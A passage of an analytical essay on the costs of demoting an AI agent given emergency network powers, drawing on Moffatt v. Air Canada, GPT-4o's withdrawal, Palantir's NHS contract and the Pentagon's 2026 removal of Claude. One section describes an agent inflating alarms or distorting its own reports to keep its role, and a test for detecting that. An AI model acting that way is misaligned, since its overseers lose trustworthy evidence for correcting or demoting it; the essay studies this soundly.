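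The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and had been careless, that the information was misleading, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

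In a message to a mailing list of lawyers, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) cautioned that the ruling was a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. The chatbot in that case had also misstated an existing policy, while an elevated agent may promise something new. A student article, *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, instead analyzes chatbot promises under apparent authority, which depends on what the business led customers to believe the chatbot could do. Under either approach, an assurance on an official page is hard to disown once people have acted on it.

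### Unwinding a process that can't be reversed

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem. A database normally treats a set of changes as a single transaction, which either succeeds completely or leaves no trace. This works badly for a process that takes hours or days, because other users have to wait for the records it has locked. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a process into smaller transactions, each of which takes effect immediately. They called the whole sequence a saga. Each step $T_i$ has a compensating step $C_i$, and the system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

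$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_1, \dots, T_j,\; C_j, \dots, C_2, C_1$$

In a saga, either every step succeeds or, if the process stops partway, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. Compensation doesn't restore the old state. If a saga has reserved an airline seat, the compensating step subtracts one from the current number of reservations. It can't put back the earlier number, because other customers may have booked or cancelled since then.

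Some steps are harder to compensate for. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest following up a mistaken letter with a second one that explains the problem, and stopping payment on a cheque. If a transaction fires a missile, there may be no compensating step. The hospital group's disclosure of its network logs is closer to the missile than to the airline seat, because a supplier can delete its copy but can't make its engineers forget what they read.

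A compensating step can also fail. The paper suggests that a programmer correct the fault and run the step again, while other users carry on because the saga isn't holding any locks. A person also has to take over if a supplier refuses to release the hospital group from a promise, which is a similar failure. Alternatively, the system can complete the remaining steps instead of undoing the earlier ones, which the paper calls forward recovery. For the hospital group, this would mean keeping a promise until it expires.

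A technical team could go wrong by following the saga's order of compensation too closely. The agent first promised the laboratory supplier access and then opened the firewall. If the group undid these steps in reverse order, it would close the firewall before dealing with the promise, and would be breaking its word in the meantime. With commitments to outsiders, it is usually safer to get their agreement before changing anything on the network.

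### A ledger of four commitments

Suppose that on day 30 the hospital group finds four commitments that outlast the agent's role, and considers whether to honour, transfer, renegotiate or break each one. The figures are invented and show the cost to the group:

| Commitment | Honour | Transfer | Renegotiate | Break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory supplier's network access until day 110 | $6,000 | $9,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
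| Backup service with 11 months left | $44,000 | $18,500 | $15,000 | $44,000 plus legal costs |
| Hourly data-sharing with another hospital's agent | $480,000 a year | $5,000 | $27,000 a year | Nothing, but the other hospital may suffer |
| Public assurance to patients | $8,000 | Not possible | $18,000 | Unknown claims and harm to patients |

The supplier's access has 80 days left. Having an engineer check its connections for an hour a day, at $75 an hour, would cost $6,000. An outside firm would charge $9,000 to manage the connection. The supplier has scheduled the installation of new equipment around these dates, so it wants $10,000 to change them and would claim $20,000 if the group cut it off. Honouring the promise is cheapest, provided the engineer does check the connections, because attackers could also use an open connection.

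The agent rented the backup service for 12 months at $4,000 a month. The group's own backups are working again, so it no longer needs the service, but $44,000 of the rent remains to be paid. If the storage firm agreed, a nearby clinic would take over the contract for $2,500 a month. The group would still pay the other $1,500 a month and $2,000 in legal fees, or $18,500 in total. The firm would also accept three months' rent to end the contract early. With $3,000 to retrieve the stored copies, that would cost $15,000, which makes it the best choice. If the group just stopped paying, the firm could sue for the rent and might delete the copies before anyone retrieved them.

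Under the data-sharing arrangement, the group's agent and another hospital's agent agreed on day 12 to exchange lists of infected machines and suspicious network addresses every hour, with no end date. Doing this by hand would take about five analysts working in shifts, at $96,000 a year each. Only software can realistically keep to that schedule, so if the group honours the agreement in its current form, it has a reason to leave the agent in its role. But the work doesn't require judgement every hour, so the group could spend $5,000 to move the exchange to a simple automatic feed that both hospitals can maintain. Alternatively, an analyst could spend an hour a day working on a list before sending it, which would cost about $27,000 a year.

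The hospital group would lose nothing by breaking the arrangement, and doing so might not even be a breach, since it isn't clear that such an open-ended exchange is a contract. But the other hospital could be badly harmed. If its agent takes the absence of new entries to mean that there are no new infections, it will keep accepting connections from machines it should block. The group should at least warn a person there before it stops. Privacy law could also override whatever the agents agreed. If the lists identify patients, the group may have to stop at once, and under article 10 of the Model Law it couldn't excuse an unlawful disclosure on the sole ground that software made it.

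The agent made the assurance to patients on day 9, when the press office was letting it update the website's page about the attack. It wrote that anyone who missed an appointment because of the attack would keep their place on the waiting list. About 600 patients stayed at home and waited for a call. A clerk needs 20 minutes to restore each place, which comes to $8,000 in total at $40 an hour. The group can't transfer the promise, because patients relied on the hospital's own website. To renegotiate it, staff would have to phone all of them with another offer, at $30 each, and any of them could refuse. A correction on the website would limit the damage only for patients who hadn't yet acted on the notice.

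If the group honours the assurance and the supplier's access, ends the backup contract early and moves the data-sharing to a feed, it will spend $34,000, about a sixth of the $200,000 that demotion costs on day 30 in the earlier example. Honouring every commitment exactly as the agent made it would cost $538,000 in the first year, nearly all of it for the data-sharing. A rule that the agent's promises lapse with its powers would be no better, because it would cost at least $64,000 for the first two commitments and leave the patients and the other hospital to bear the rest.

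### Human officials bind their successors too

None of this is unique to AI. When a procurement manager retires, the next manager has to honour the contracts left behind, and nobody treats this as a reason to keep people out of the job. The law draws little distinction between a manager's commitments and an agent's. If an elevated agent made only four commitments in a month, the hospital group could deal with them much as it deals with a retiring manager's.

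The first practical difference is the number of commitments. A manager might make ten agreements during a month-long emergency, while an agent that talks to every supplier at once might make 300. At 20 minutes each, somebody could read and sort the manager's agreements in less than half a day. The agent's would take 100 hours, and the reader couldn't safely stop early because the most expensive agreement might be the 280th.

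The speed of negotiation also matters, because two agents can reach an agreement before anyone knows they are discussing it, and can then keep changing it. Managers send drafts back and forth for days, which gives a lawyer or a colleague a chance to object. If the two hospitals' agents revised their terms every hour from day 12 to day 30, they would produce 432 versions, and staff would have to work out which one was in force. An agent that misunderstands its instructions can also make the same mistaken promise to every supplier in an afternoon.

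An agent's promises may be better documented than a retired manager's, because software can keep every message it sends, while a manager may have promised something over lunch and written nothing down. UNCITRAL's guide lists operation logs among the information parties might disclose to each other, but warns that the logs may not be available when an outside company provides the system. The hospital group would need to secure its copy of the records before the demotion, because missing evidence can weaken its case. Air Canada tried to rely on the terms of its contract with Moffatt but never gave the tribunal the relevant pages, so that defence failed. It also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, and the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure.

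A new procurement manager also takes over the predecessor's post, which comes with the time and the duty to carry out what the predecessor agreed to. But when the hospital group demotes its agent, it abolishes the emergency post. The laboratory supplier still expects somebody to confirm each connection until day 110, and unless the group assigns that work to a named person, it will break the promise without deciding to.

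## Who comes to want the agent kept in its role

Lost skills, dependent software and outstanding promises would make demotion costly even if everyone at the hospital group wanted it. But by day 30, many of the people the chief information officer consults will probably want to keep the agent in its role, some of them for good reasons.

### How working together creates supporters

The night engineers have learned that the agent sometimes mistakes the Sunday backup for data theft, so they check that alarm and trust most of the others. People often prefer a tool whose faults they know to an unfamiliar one, and the engineers may judge this agent more accurately than anyone else. Demoting it would make most of that knowledge useless, which gives them a reason to oppose the demotion even if the alternative would work just as well once they got used to it. Some military users of Claude similarly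 put off removing it in 2026.

Outside firms want the agent kept in its role because it responds quickly. It answers the laboratory supplier within seconds on a Saturday night, when a person might not reply until Monday. The hospital group bears most of the risk, since the supplier loses little when a bad firewall rule cuts off a ward. The supplier's preference therefore reflects fast service and is poor evidence that the role is worth its dangers.

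Managers are easier to blame for demoting the agent than for keeping it in its role. If the drug charts fail the night after a demotion, people will connect the failure with whoever ordered the demotion. A chief information officer who extended the grant can say that this looked like the cautious choice, even if the agent then causes the same failure. Ending the role may also feel like admitting that granting it was a mistake, even when it wasn't.

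The agent's supplier earns more if the agent keeps its role. Suppose it charges $5,000 a month for an agent that reads logs and $25,000 for one with emergency powers. Demotion would cost it $240,000 a year, so it can afford to offer a discount, free training or a well-designed report on the attacks the agent has stopped. The patients who would be spared an outage if the agent were demoted don't know they would benefit, and nobody represents them when the decision is made.

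### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

The clearest case of attached users reversing a withdrawal involves a consumer chatbot. OpenAI's GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when the company launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company reversed its decision within 24 hours. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February.

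GPT-4o had no emergency role, and OpenAI replaced it rather than demoting it. GPT-5 took over the same work, so the case is evidence about attachment to a particular model. Users of a demoted agent would also lose the service it provided, which could make them object more.

By January 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. The share must have been higher among paying customers, because OpenAI had restored the model only for them. The company gave no comparable figure for August, when the protest succeeded.

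Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 13% described dependence in their work, and 27% described an emotional attachment. The first group had learned the model's quirks and built their prompts and routines around them, much as the night engineers have done. Complaints about rights appeared in 16 of the 31 posts that used the most coercive language about OpenAI's withdrawal of the model, such as "forced" or "imposed", compared with about 15% of the rest. With so few posts, this is only a hint that the way a model is withdrawn affects how hard people fight it.

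A much larger study, Yiwen Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), covers 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. About 22,900 of them gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it, and each could count under two headings:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of the replies | 30.6% |
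| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical value | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a shared working history | 11.4% |

Only 2.3% of the posts that could be classified were mainly about alternatives or how to switch. Both studies sampled people who used a protest hashtag, so neither shows how common these feelings were among ChatGPT's users. Yiwen Wu also sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model.

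Posting peaked around the final retirement in February 2026, but this time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision. In the months between, it had made newer models warmer and better at creative work, and most people had moved to them. GPT-4o seems to have become easier to withdraw during the reprieve, probably because it was no longer the default and few new users were starting to rely on it. Extending an agent's emergency powers usually makes the agent harder to demote, because it keeps all its duties.

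*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese and English reactions to the model's first removal, warns that attachment could eventually make it politically or psychologically infeasible to change a model. It recommends measuring attachment before that happens. OpenAI was evidently still able to retire GPT-4o, since the protest delayed the retirement by only about six months.

### Palantir and the NHS

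Palantir's work for England's National Health Service (NHS) shows how a temporary emergency arrangement can lead to a much larger one. In March 2020 the American data company began helping with the Covid-19 Datastore for a nominal £1. The datastore brought together information for the pandemic response. A £23 million deal followed. The campaign group Foxglove challenged it in court, and the government conceded the case in 2021.

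In November 2023 a consortium led by Palantir won the contract for the Federated Data Platform, which links patient and hospital data across the NHS. The contract is worth up to £330 million over as many as seven years. NHS England's *Contract explainer* stresses that many people assessed the bids and that the NHS committed itself in stages, so officials didn't quietly renew an emergency contract. But the NHS had piloted ideas for the new platform on its existing one, which probably gave Palantir an advantage whatever the merits of its bid.

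By 2026 many politicians wanted to end Palantir's NHS contract. Reuters' *UK lawmakers call Palantir's role in public sector an unacceptable weakness* (2026) reports that in June the House of Commons science committee warned of lock-in and urged ministers to use a break clause. On 16 November the health minister James Frith announced that the contract would continue for two more years and end in March 2029. It could have ended in 2027 or run until 2031, according to The Bear (2026) in the newsletter *Deep Dive*. Stan's *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (2026) reports that a new tender will start in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said that the NHS must avoid over-dependence. He didn't say whether Palantir could bid again.

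The government's main reasons for continuing the programme were results and continuity of care. In a written answer to Parliament in April 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *NHS: Palantir* (2026), the minister Zubir Ahmed said the programme had exceeded every target since March 2024 and was among the 14% of major government programmes rated "Green", or on track, in July 2025.

Critics think the contract locks the NHS in to Palantir. In an April debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), an MP argued that the NHS is paying for a subscription and will own no software or intellectual property when it ends. *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, by Foxglove's Hegarty (2026), quotes an email in which Palantir's chief lobbyist told MPs the company would use the extra time "to better position itself for future contracts". Foxglove is campaigning to remove Palantir, but the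 quotation is plausible because almost any supplier would do the same.

Another newsletter, *One end date is not an exit* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), reports that Foxglove also says the contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support if the NHS ends it. If so, the NHS could have used the break clause in 2027 and still had help until 2029, which weakens the continuity argument. Arranging a successor would have been harder. If a tender takes 18 months, the NHS would have had to start one by mid-2025 to choose a successor by the beginning of 2027, and moving the data would have taken longer still. By November 2026, ministers who wanted to leave quickly would have had few good ways to do so.

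The platform isn't an AI agent and doesn't make emergency decisions for the NHS. The extension also doesn't prove lock-in, because the NHS might choose the same platform again today. To judge whether it would, ministers need to know how much good the platform does.

### When the agent supplies the evidence

In June 2026 an MP asked the government whether it would publish the criteria for using the break clause. The minister, Preet Kaur Gill, began her answer with the platform's benefits, saying it had helped more than 100,000 additional patients reach an operating theatre (Parallel Parliament, *NHS: Databases*, 2026).

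NHS England publishes two kinds of benefit figure for its Federated Data Platform. One counts what staff do with the platform's tools, such as how many records they review, which shows that they use the tools but not that they need them. The other compares a hospital's performance before and after it adopted a tool. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)* explains that these comparisons can't establish cause and effect because they don't control for other changes. NHS England added a warning about this to its methods page in June 2026, and agreed to put one on the main benefits page after the regulator's investigation.

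OPTICA is a tool that helps hospitals plan when patients can go home. NHS England reported that, in hospitals that used it, delays fell by 13.58% among patients who stayed more than a week. The Health Foundation (2026), an independent charity, compared NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, with and without the tool and found no meaningful difference. Trusts that adopted OPTICA were already improving and continued to do so at about the same rate. If delays are already falling by 1% a month, the average for the year after a tool arrives will be about 11% lower than for the year before, even if the tool has no effect.

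NHS England has a reasonable reply to the charity's analysis. The Office for Statistics Regulation reports that the charity looked at all patients, while NHS England looked only at those who stayed more than seven days, the group it intends the tool for. A real benefit for this group could be hard to see in the larger one. Imperial College London is carrying out an independent evaluation, but its final report is due in 2029, and the NHS may choose the next supplier before then. If so, it would have to base that choice on earlier findings.

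The NHS produced these figures itself, partly from the platform's own data. The hospital group's position is worse, because its agent also produces the evidence on whether the emergency is over. Suppose the agent checks 50,000 connections a night and wrongly flags one in a thousand. It will raise about 50 alarms a night even with no attacker in the network. If the emergency ends only after a week without alarms, it will practically never end. The agent's monthly report may also list every machine it isolated as an attack prevented, and nobody can see what would have happened if it had left those machines alone.

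Small errors of this kind matter more as demotion gets more expensive. In the earlier example, demoting the agent on day 30 looks worthwhile unless the group overestimates the role's monthly benefit by more than about $21,700, which would put it at more than double its true value. At month 6, an overestimate of about $830 is enough to make keeping the agent look cheaper. Counting a few false alarms as successes could easily produce an error of that size.

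The agent doesn't have to want to stay for any of this to happen. Its developer may have tuned it to miss as few attacks as possible, which is sensible during an emergency but also produces false alarms that prolong it. A model may also judge its own work too generously. In an experiment described in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told GPT-4o in some runs that it was ChatGPT and in others that it was Google's Gemini Flash, then had it evaluate software linked to one or the other. They call the self-preference they found across their studies extreme. The same bias could lead an agent to review a month of its own firewall changes favourably without any plan to keep its role, though that task differs from evaluating software.

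Deliberate self-preservation, in which the agent distorts its reports to keep its role, would be more serious, and the hospital group would need different evidence to establish it. The group could give the agent the same night's traffic twice, once telling it that the results will decide its future and once not. An oversensitive alarm should produce about the same count both times. If the count rises only when the role is at stake, recalibrating the alarm won't solve the problem.

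### Do people defend the agent because it works?

People who want a system kept often have good reasons. At a parliamentary hearing on the NHS platform in June 2026, Dr Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health research organisation, said that there were "definitely some benefits" from bringing data together, then discussed how difficult they were to measure, according to a transcript from UK Parliament. The Health Foundation accepted that staff might value OPTICA for reasons its analysis didn't cover. If the hospital group dismissed its engineers' praise for the agent as attachment, it would be ignoring the people who know the agent best.

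The group needs to distinguish the one-time losses caused by demotion from the continuing benefits of the role. Suppose the engineers say they would lose ten hours a week if the agent were demoted. If the loss lasts eight weeks, while they get used to the older tools, it comes to 80 hours and counts as a one-time loss. If it never ends, the ten hours are a continuing benefit of the role, which comes to 1,040 hours over two years. Engineers can't easily tell the two apart in their first week without the agent, so the group should ask them again after two months.

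The group could also give engineers incident reports by the agent and by a colleague, in the same format and without names, and ask which they would rather act on. If the engineers prefer the agent's reports only when they know who wrote them, their preference isn't based on the reports themselves.

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) similarly tested the complaint that GPT-4o's successors had lost their empathy. They ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times with each of three models and had a language model score the replies out of ten. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and the newer GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-5-mini scored higher for noticing a crisis (9.20 compared with 8.41) but lower for avoiding unsafe advice.

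This is some evidence, though not strong, that users were missing something other than empathy. GPT-5-mini is smaller than the GPT-5 model that replaced GPT-4o, and most scores were so close to the maximum that real differences might not show. Scripted conversations also can't reproduce months of shared history. Losing it was a real loss for users who relied on it, but a new user choosing between the two models would have had no reason to consider it. The study didn't test creative work either, so users who preferred GPT-4o for writing may have been right.

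The hospital group could get better evidence by demoting the agent at different times in different hospitals. NHS England says trusts are hard to compare because they adopted the platform on different dates, but the hospital group can choose its own dates. It could pick two of its six hospitals at random to go first, give staff two months to relearn the work, and then compare the two hospitals' outages, delays and overtime with those of the other four. If the two do no worse, the agent's supporters were probably defending what they were used to. The comparison will be misleading if all six share a firewall, because the agent would still be protecting the two where it had been demoted.

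## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

When the US military removed Claude from its classified systems in 2026, it had a six-month deadline and a war to fight, and many users thought the order was a mistake. The process was less orderly than a hospital-by-hospital trial, but officials and contractors described it to reporters as it happened. Their accounts provide an unusually public record of what happens when a large organisation takes away an AI system that its staff and software rely on.

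### How the military came to rely on Claude

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* It did so by working with Palantir and Amazon Web Services (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026). A $200 million defence contract followed in July 2025. In February 2026 Claude was still the only AI model available in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), and the military had used it a month earlier in the raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

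Anthropic had also worked harder than its rivals to win customers like the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence who led the department's negotiations with the company, acknowledged that Claude had become "deeply embedded" there. He said that other AI companies had been less aggressive about supplying forward-deployed engineers, who work alongside a customer's own staff (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

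Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent. It sat on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and had no connection to weapons. Some developers did build agents with Claude to search through large amounts of data, but no report describes Claude holding anything like the hospital agent's power to change a network by itself. Analysts who lost Claude lost a fast way to find and summarise information. The hospital's help desk would have to take back decisions that the agent had been making alone, which is probably harder.

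### The dispute over contract terms

The Pentagon's dependence on Claude helped start the dispute. After the Maduro raid, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used its model. Anthropic describes the question as routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access. Michael says he began to worry that the software might fail, or refuse an instruction, during the next operation. He told Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, and recalls "a whoa moment for the whole leadership" when they realised they had no alternative.

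In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to accept the same terms, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

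The Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't be able to restrict lawful uses of a critical capability, because that would insert the supplier into the chain of command and put troops at risk. Michael also feared that a rogue developer could sabotage the model. Anthropic said its two exceptions covered broad areas of use and gave it no part in operational decisions. It argued that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

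Neither side's case depended on Claude doing its existing work badly, and Axios reported that Pentagon officials praised its abilities even as they threatened to drop it. The removal therefore differed from a demotion after an emergency, when an organisation can tell its staff that the need has passed. The Pentagon's analysts still had the same work to do, and many of them thought they were losing the best tool for it.

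### Why reports give different dates for the designation

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered most federal agencies to stop using the company's technology immediately but gave the Pentagon six months to do so (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Shortly after the deadline, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. His post also barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic" (quoted in Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026).

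Some news reports date the designation to February and others to 3 March or 5 March. They are describing different steps:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces the designation on X |
| 3 March | Hegseth makes the formal determination |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives the notice by email |
| 5 March | The Pentagon says publicly that it has informed the company |
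| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders the removal of Anthropic's products |

*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the appeals court's opinion, which is the source for the formal steps of 3, 4 and 6 March. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports the public statement of 5 March. The order of 6 March set the deadline for the people doing the work. It required removal "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at most, which meant by 2 September. Six months from Trump's announcement would have been 27 August.

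### The phase-out during the Iran war

Trump gave his order on the eve of the war with Iran, and the military kept using Claude during it. Claude was part of Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analysing intelligence and selecting targets. Capital Brief, citing sources who spoke to The Washington Post, reported that Maven was providing real-time targeting and ranking targets in Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to other models.

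The Pentagon had formally declared Claude a national security risk and was still relying on it in combat. These positions are compatible, since a model might be too risky to keep for years but less risky than a sudden gap in the middle of a war. Amodei made a similar point when he said that troops shouldn't lose important tools during major combat operations, and Anthropic discussed a "smooth transition" with the Pentagon. Trump threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help with the phase-out. Both sides evidently expected the Pentagon to need Anthropic's help to stop using Claude. A hospital group would also need its supplier's help, but could only invoke its contract to get it.

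The war made this a bad time to remove Claude, but the model had already been on classified networks for more than a year when the fighting began. The case is therefore evidence about removing an AI system during an emergency, not about a role that was created in an emergency and outlasted it.

The removal seems to have progressed unevenly over the next few months. In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By July the Air Force Research Laboratory had told its contractors to remove every Anthropic product by 1 September, ahead of the Pentagon's deadline, according to the Taiwanese outlet TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), which cites Breaking Defense.

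### Two court rulings and the end of use

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged both designations. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of them (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). Lin found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

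On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, 2–1. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail.

Ten days later, on 5 October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, relays the BBC's account that the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but was about two months late because so many systems contained Claude. Counting from the end of August to 5 October, the delay was closer to five weeks.

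On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Even if Anthropic wins, Claude may not return to classified networks, because the Pentagon could still refuse Anthropic's terms.

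### What the removal cost

Most of what is known about the costs comes from a Reuters report that Air Force Times published early in the phase-out. Its sources were Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors, many anonymous. They were well placed to know what the removal involved, but most also liked Claude and didn't want to lose it. None estimated the total cost of the work.

They expected recertification to take the longest. Any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network. One contractor thought this could take months. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an existing one. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon in general "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months".

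Maven needed rebuilding as well as recertifying. It used many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that people had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One source said that Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of the software. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models is simple. Both accounts can be true, because a technician can connect a different model in minutes, but somebody then has to test each prompt. A prompt that produced a reliable list with Claude might produce an incomplete one with another model. Code written with Claude Code that doesn't call Claude might keep working unchanged, but the reports don't show how much of Maven was code like this.

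Some of Claude's work went back to people. An official said staff were now querying large datasets by hand, sometimes with tools such as Microsoft Excel, and called the change wasteful. Saunders also spoke of lost productivity. Nobody published measurements of how much the work slowed, or of whether analysts made more mistakes or ran fewer queries.

Developers stood to lose Claude Code and the agents they had built to sift through data. A senior official acknowledged their frustration but said they shouldn't depend on a single tool. Some of the loss probably came from the model's connections to other software, not the model itself. In September a US official told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. That is twelve times as fast, but it isn't a fair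 comparison of models, because the official was talking about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI service, and complained that it didn't let users build agents or connect it to their email. A better model with the same restrictions might not have helped much.

Users also had to unlearn habits. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, worried that it would get slightly worse during the change. Suppose Claude sometimes misread dates in scanned reports, and its replacement confuses towns with similar names. An analyst who has learned to check every date will keep doing so and may fail to notice a wrong town. The people who knew Claude best had the most to relearn, and this effort is easy to overlook because nobody is billed for it.

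### Staff who waited for a settlement

Some staff made Claude harder to replace by putting off the work. A Pentagon technologist said that people were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The number of workflows to replace was therefore growing after the order to replace them. If a team had 40 workflows in March and built two more each week, it would have 92 to replace by the end of a 26-week phase-out.

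Others hoped the order wouldn't last. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in case the government and Anthropic reached an agreement before the deadline. Contractors also had to choose between moving quickly to OpenAI, Google or xAI and removing Claude in a way that would let them bring it back.

Waiting like this can be reasonable for a team. Suppose it could move its work now for $1 million, or wait and either pay $1.3 million for a rushed move at the end or pay nothing if the two sides settled. Waiting is cheaper on average if the chance of a settlement is above about 23%. That may have seemed likely enough in March, when Amodei described recent talks as productive, although Michael declared them dead. But the calculation leaves out whatever risk led to the order, most of which the team doesn't bear.

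The bet failed for military teams. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed the blacklist on 3 September, a day after its own deadline. Howard Lutnick is the commerce secretary, and Curi describes an administration that was "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic, which must have encouraged people to wait. The agency's chief information officer may have done better. If the agency was civilian, Lin's ruling lifted the ban exactly six months after Trump announced it, so the delay could have saved the agency the whole cost of moving, though through a court ruling rather than a settlement.

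### How the forecasts compare with the outcome

On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Set beside the earlier forecasts, the removal took longer than the Pentagon planned and much less time than Saunders's figure suggests:

| Forecast or target | Outcome |
|---|---|
| More than a month before the move could start, as of 17 March (Stanley) | The Pentagon was still testing replacements in early June |
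| Complete removal by 2 September (the 180-day order) | About 90% moved by 10 September, and use ended by 5 October |
| 12 to 18 months to certify a new system in place of an old one (Saunders) | Other models took over within about seven months |

Saunders wasn't necessarily wrong, because he was describing the replacement of a whole system, whereas Maven stayed in place and Palantir changed the model inside it. The Pentagon also sets its own certification requirements and had strong reasons to hurry. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, so at least one replacement was available from the start. AI coding tools may also have made the rebuilding cheaper, though none of the officials or contractors said so. A company that needs an outside regulator's approval, or has no senior official pressing for the change, would probably move more slowly.

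Michael's 90% is also hard to interpret because he didn't say what he was counting. If he was counting systems, the 90% could all be simple chat tools, while the most complicated systems had not yet been moved. If he was counting volume of use, a few large systems could account for nearly all of it.

It is also unclear when Maven moved off Claude. Michael said all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", but he didn't name a month, and he had led the dispute with Anthropic, so he had a reason to present the removal as nearly finished. The BBC's account, as 정 relays it, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude and doesn't say which moved last.

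Any estimate of how hard such systems are to change depends heavily on the date. If Stanley was right that the move couldn't start until after mid-April, and "months ago" means July at the latest, Palantir replaced the model in a major targeting system in about three months, during a war.

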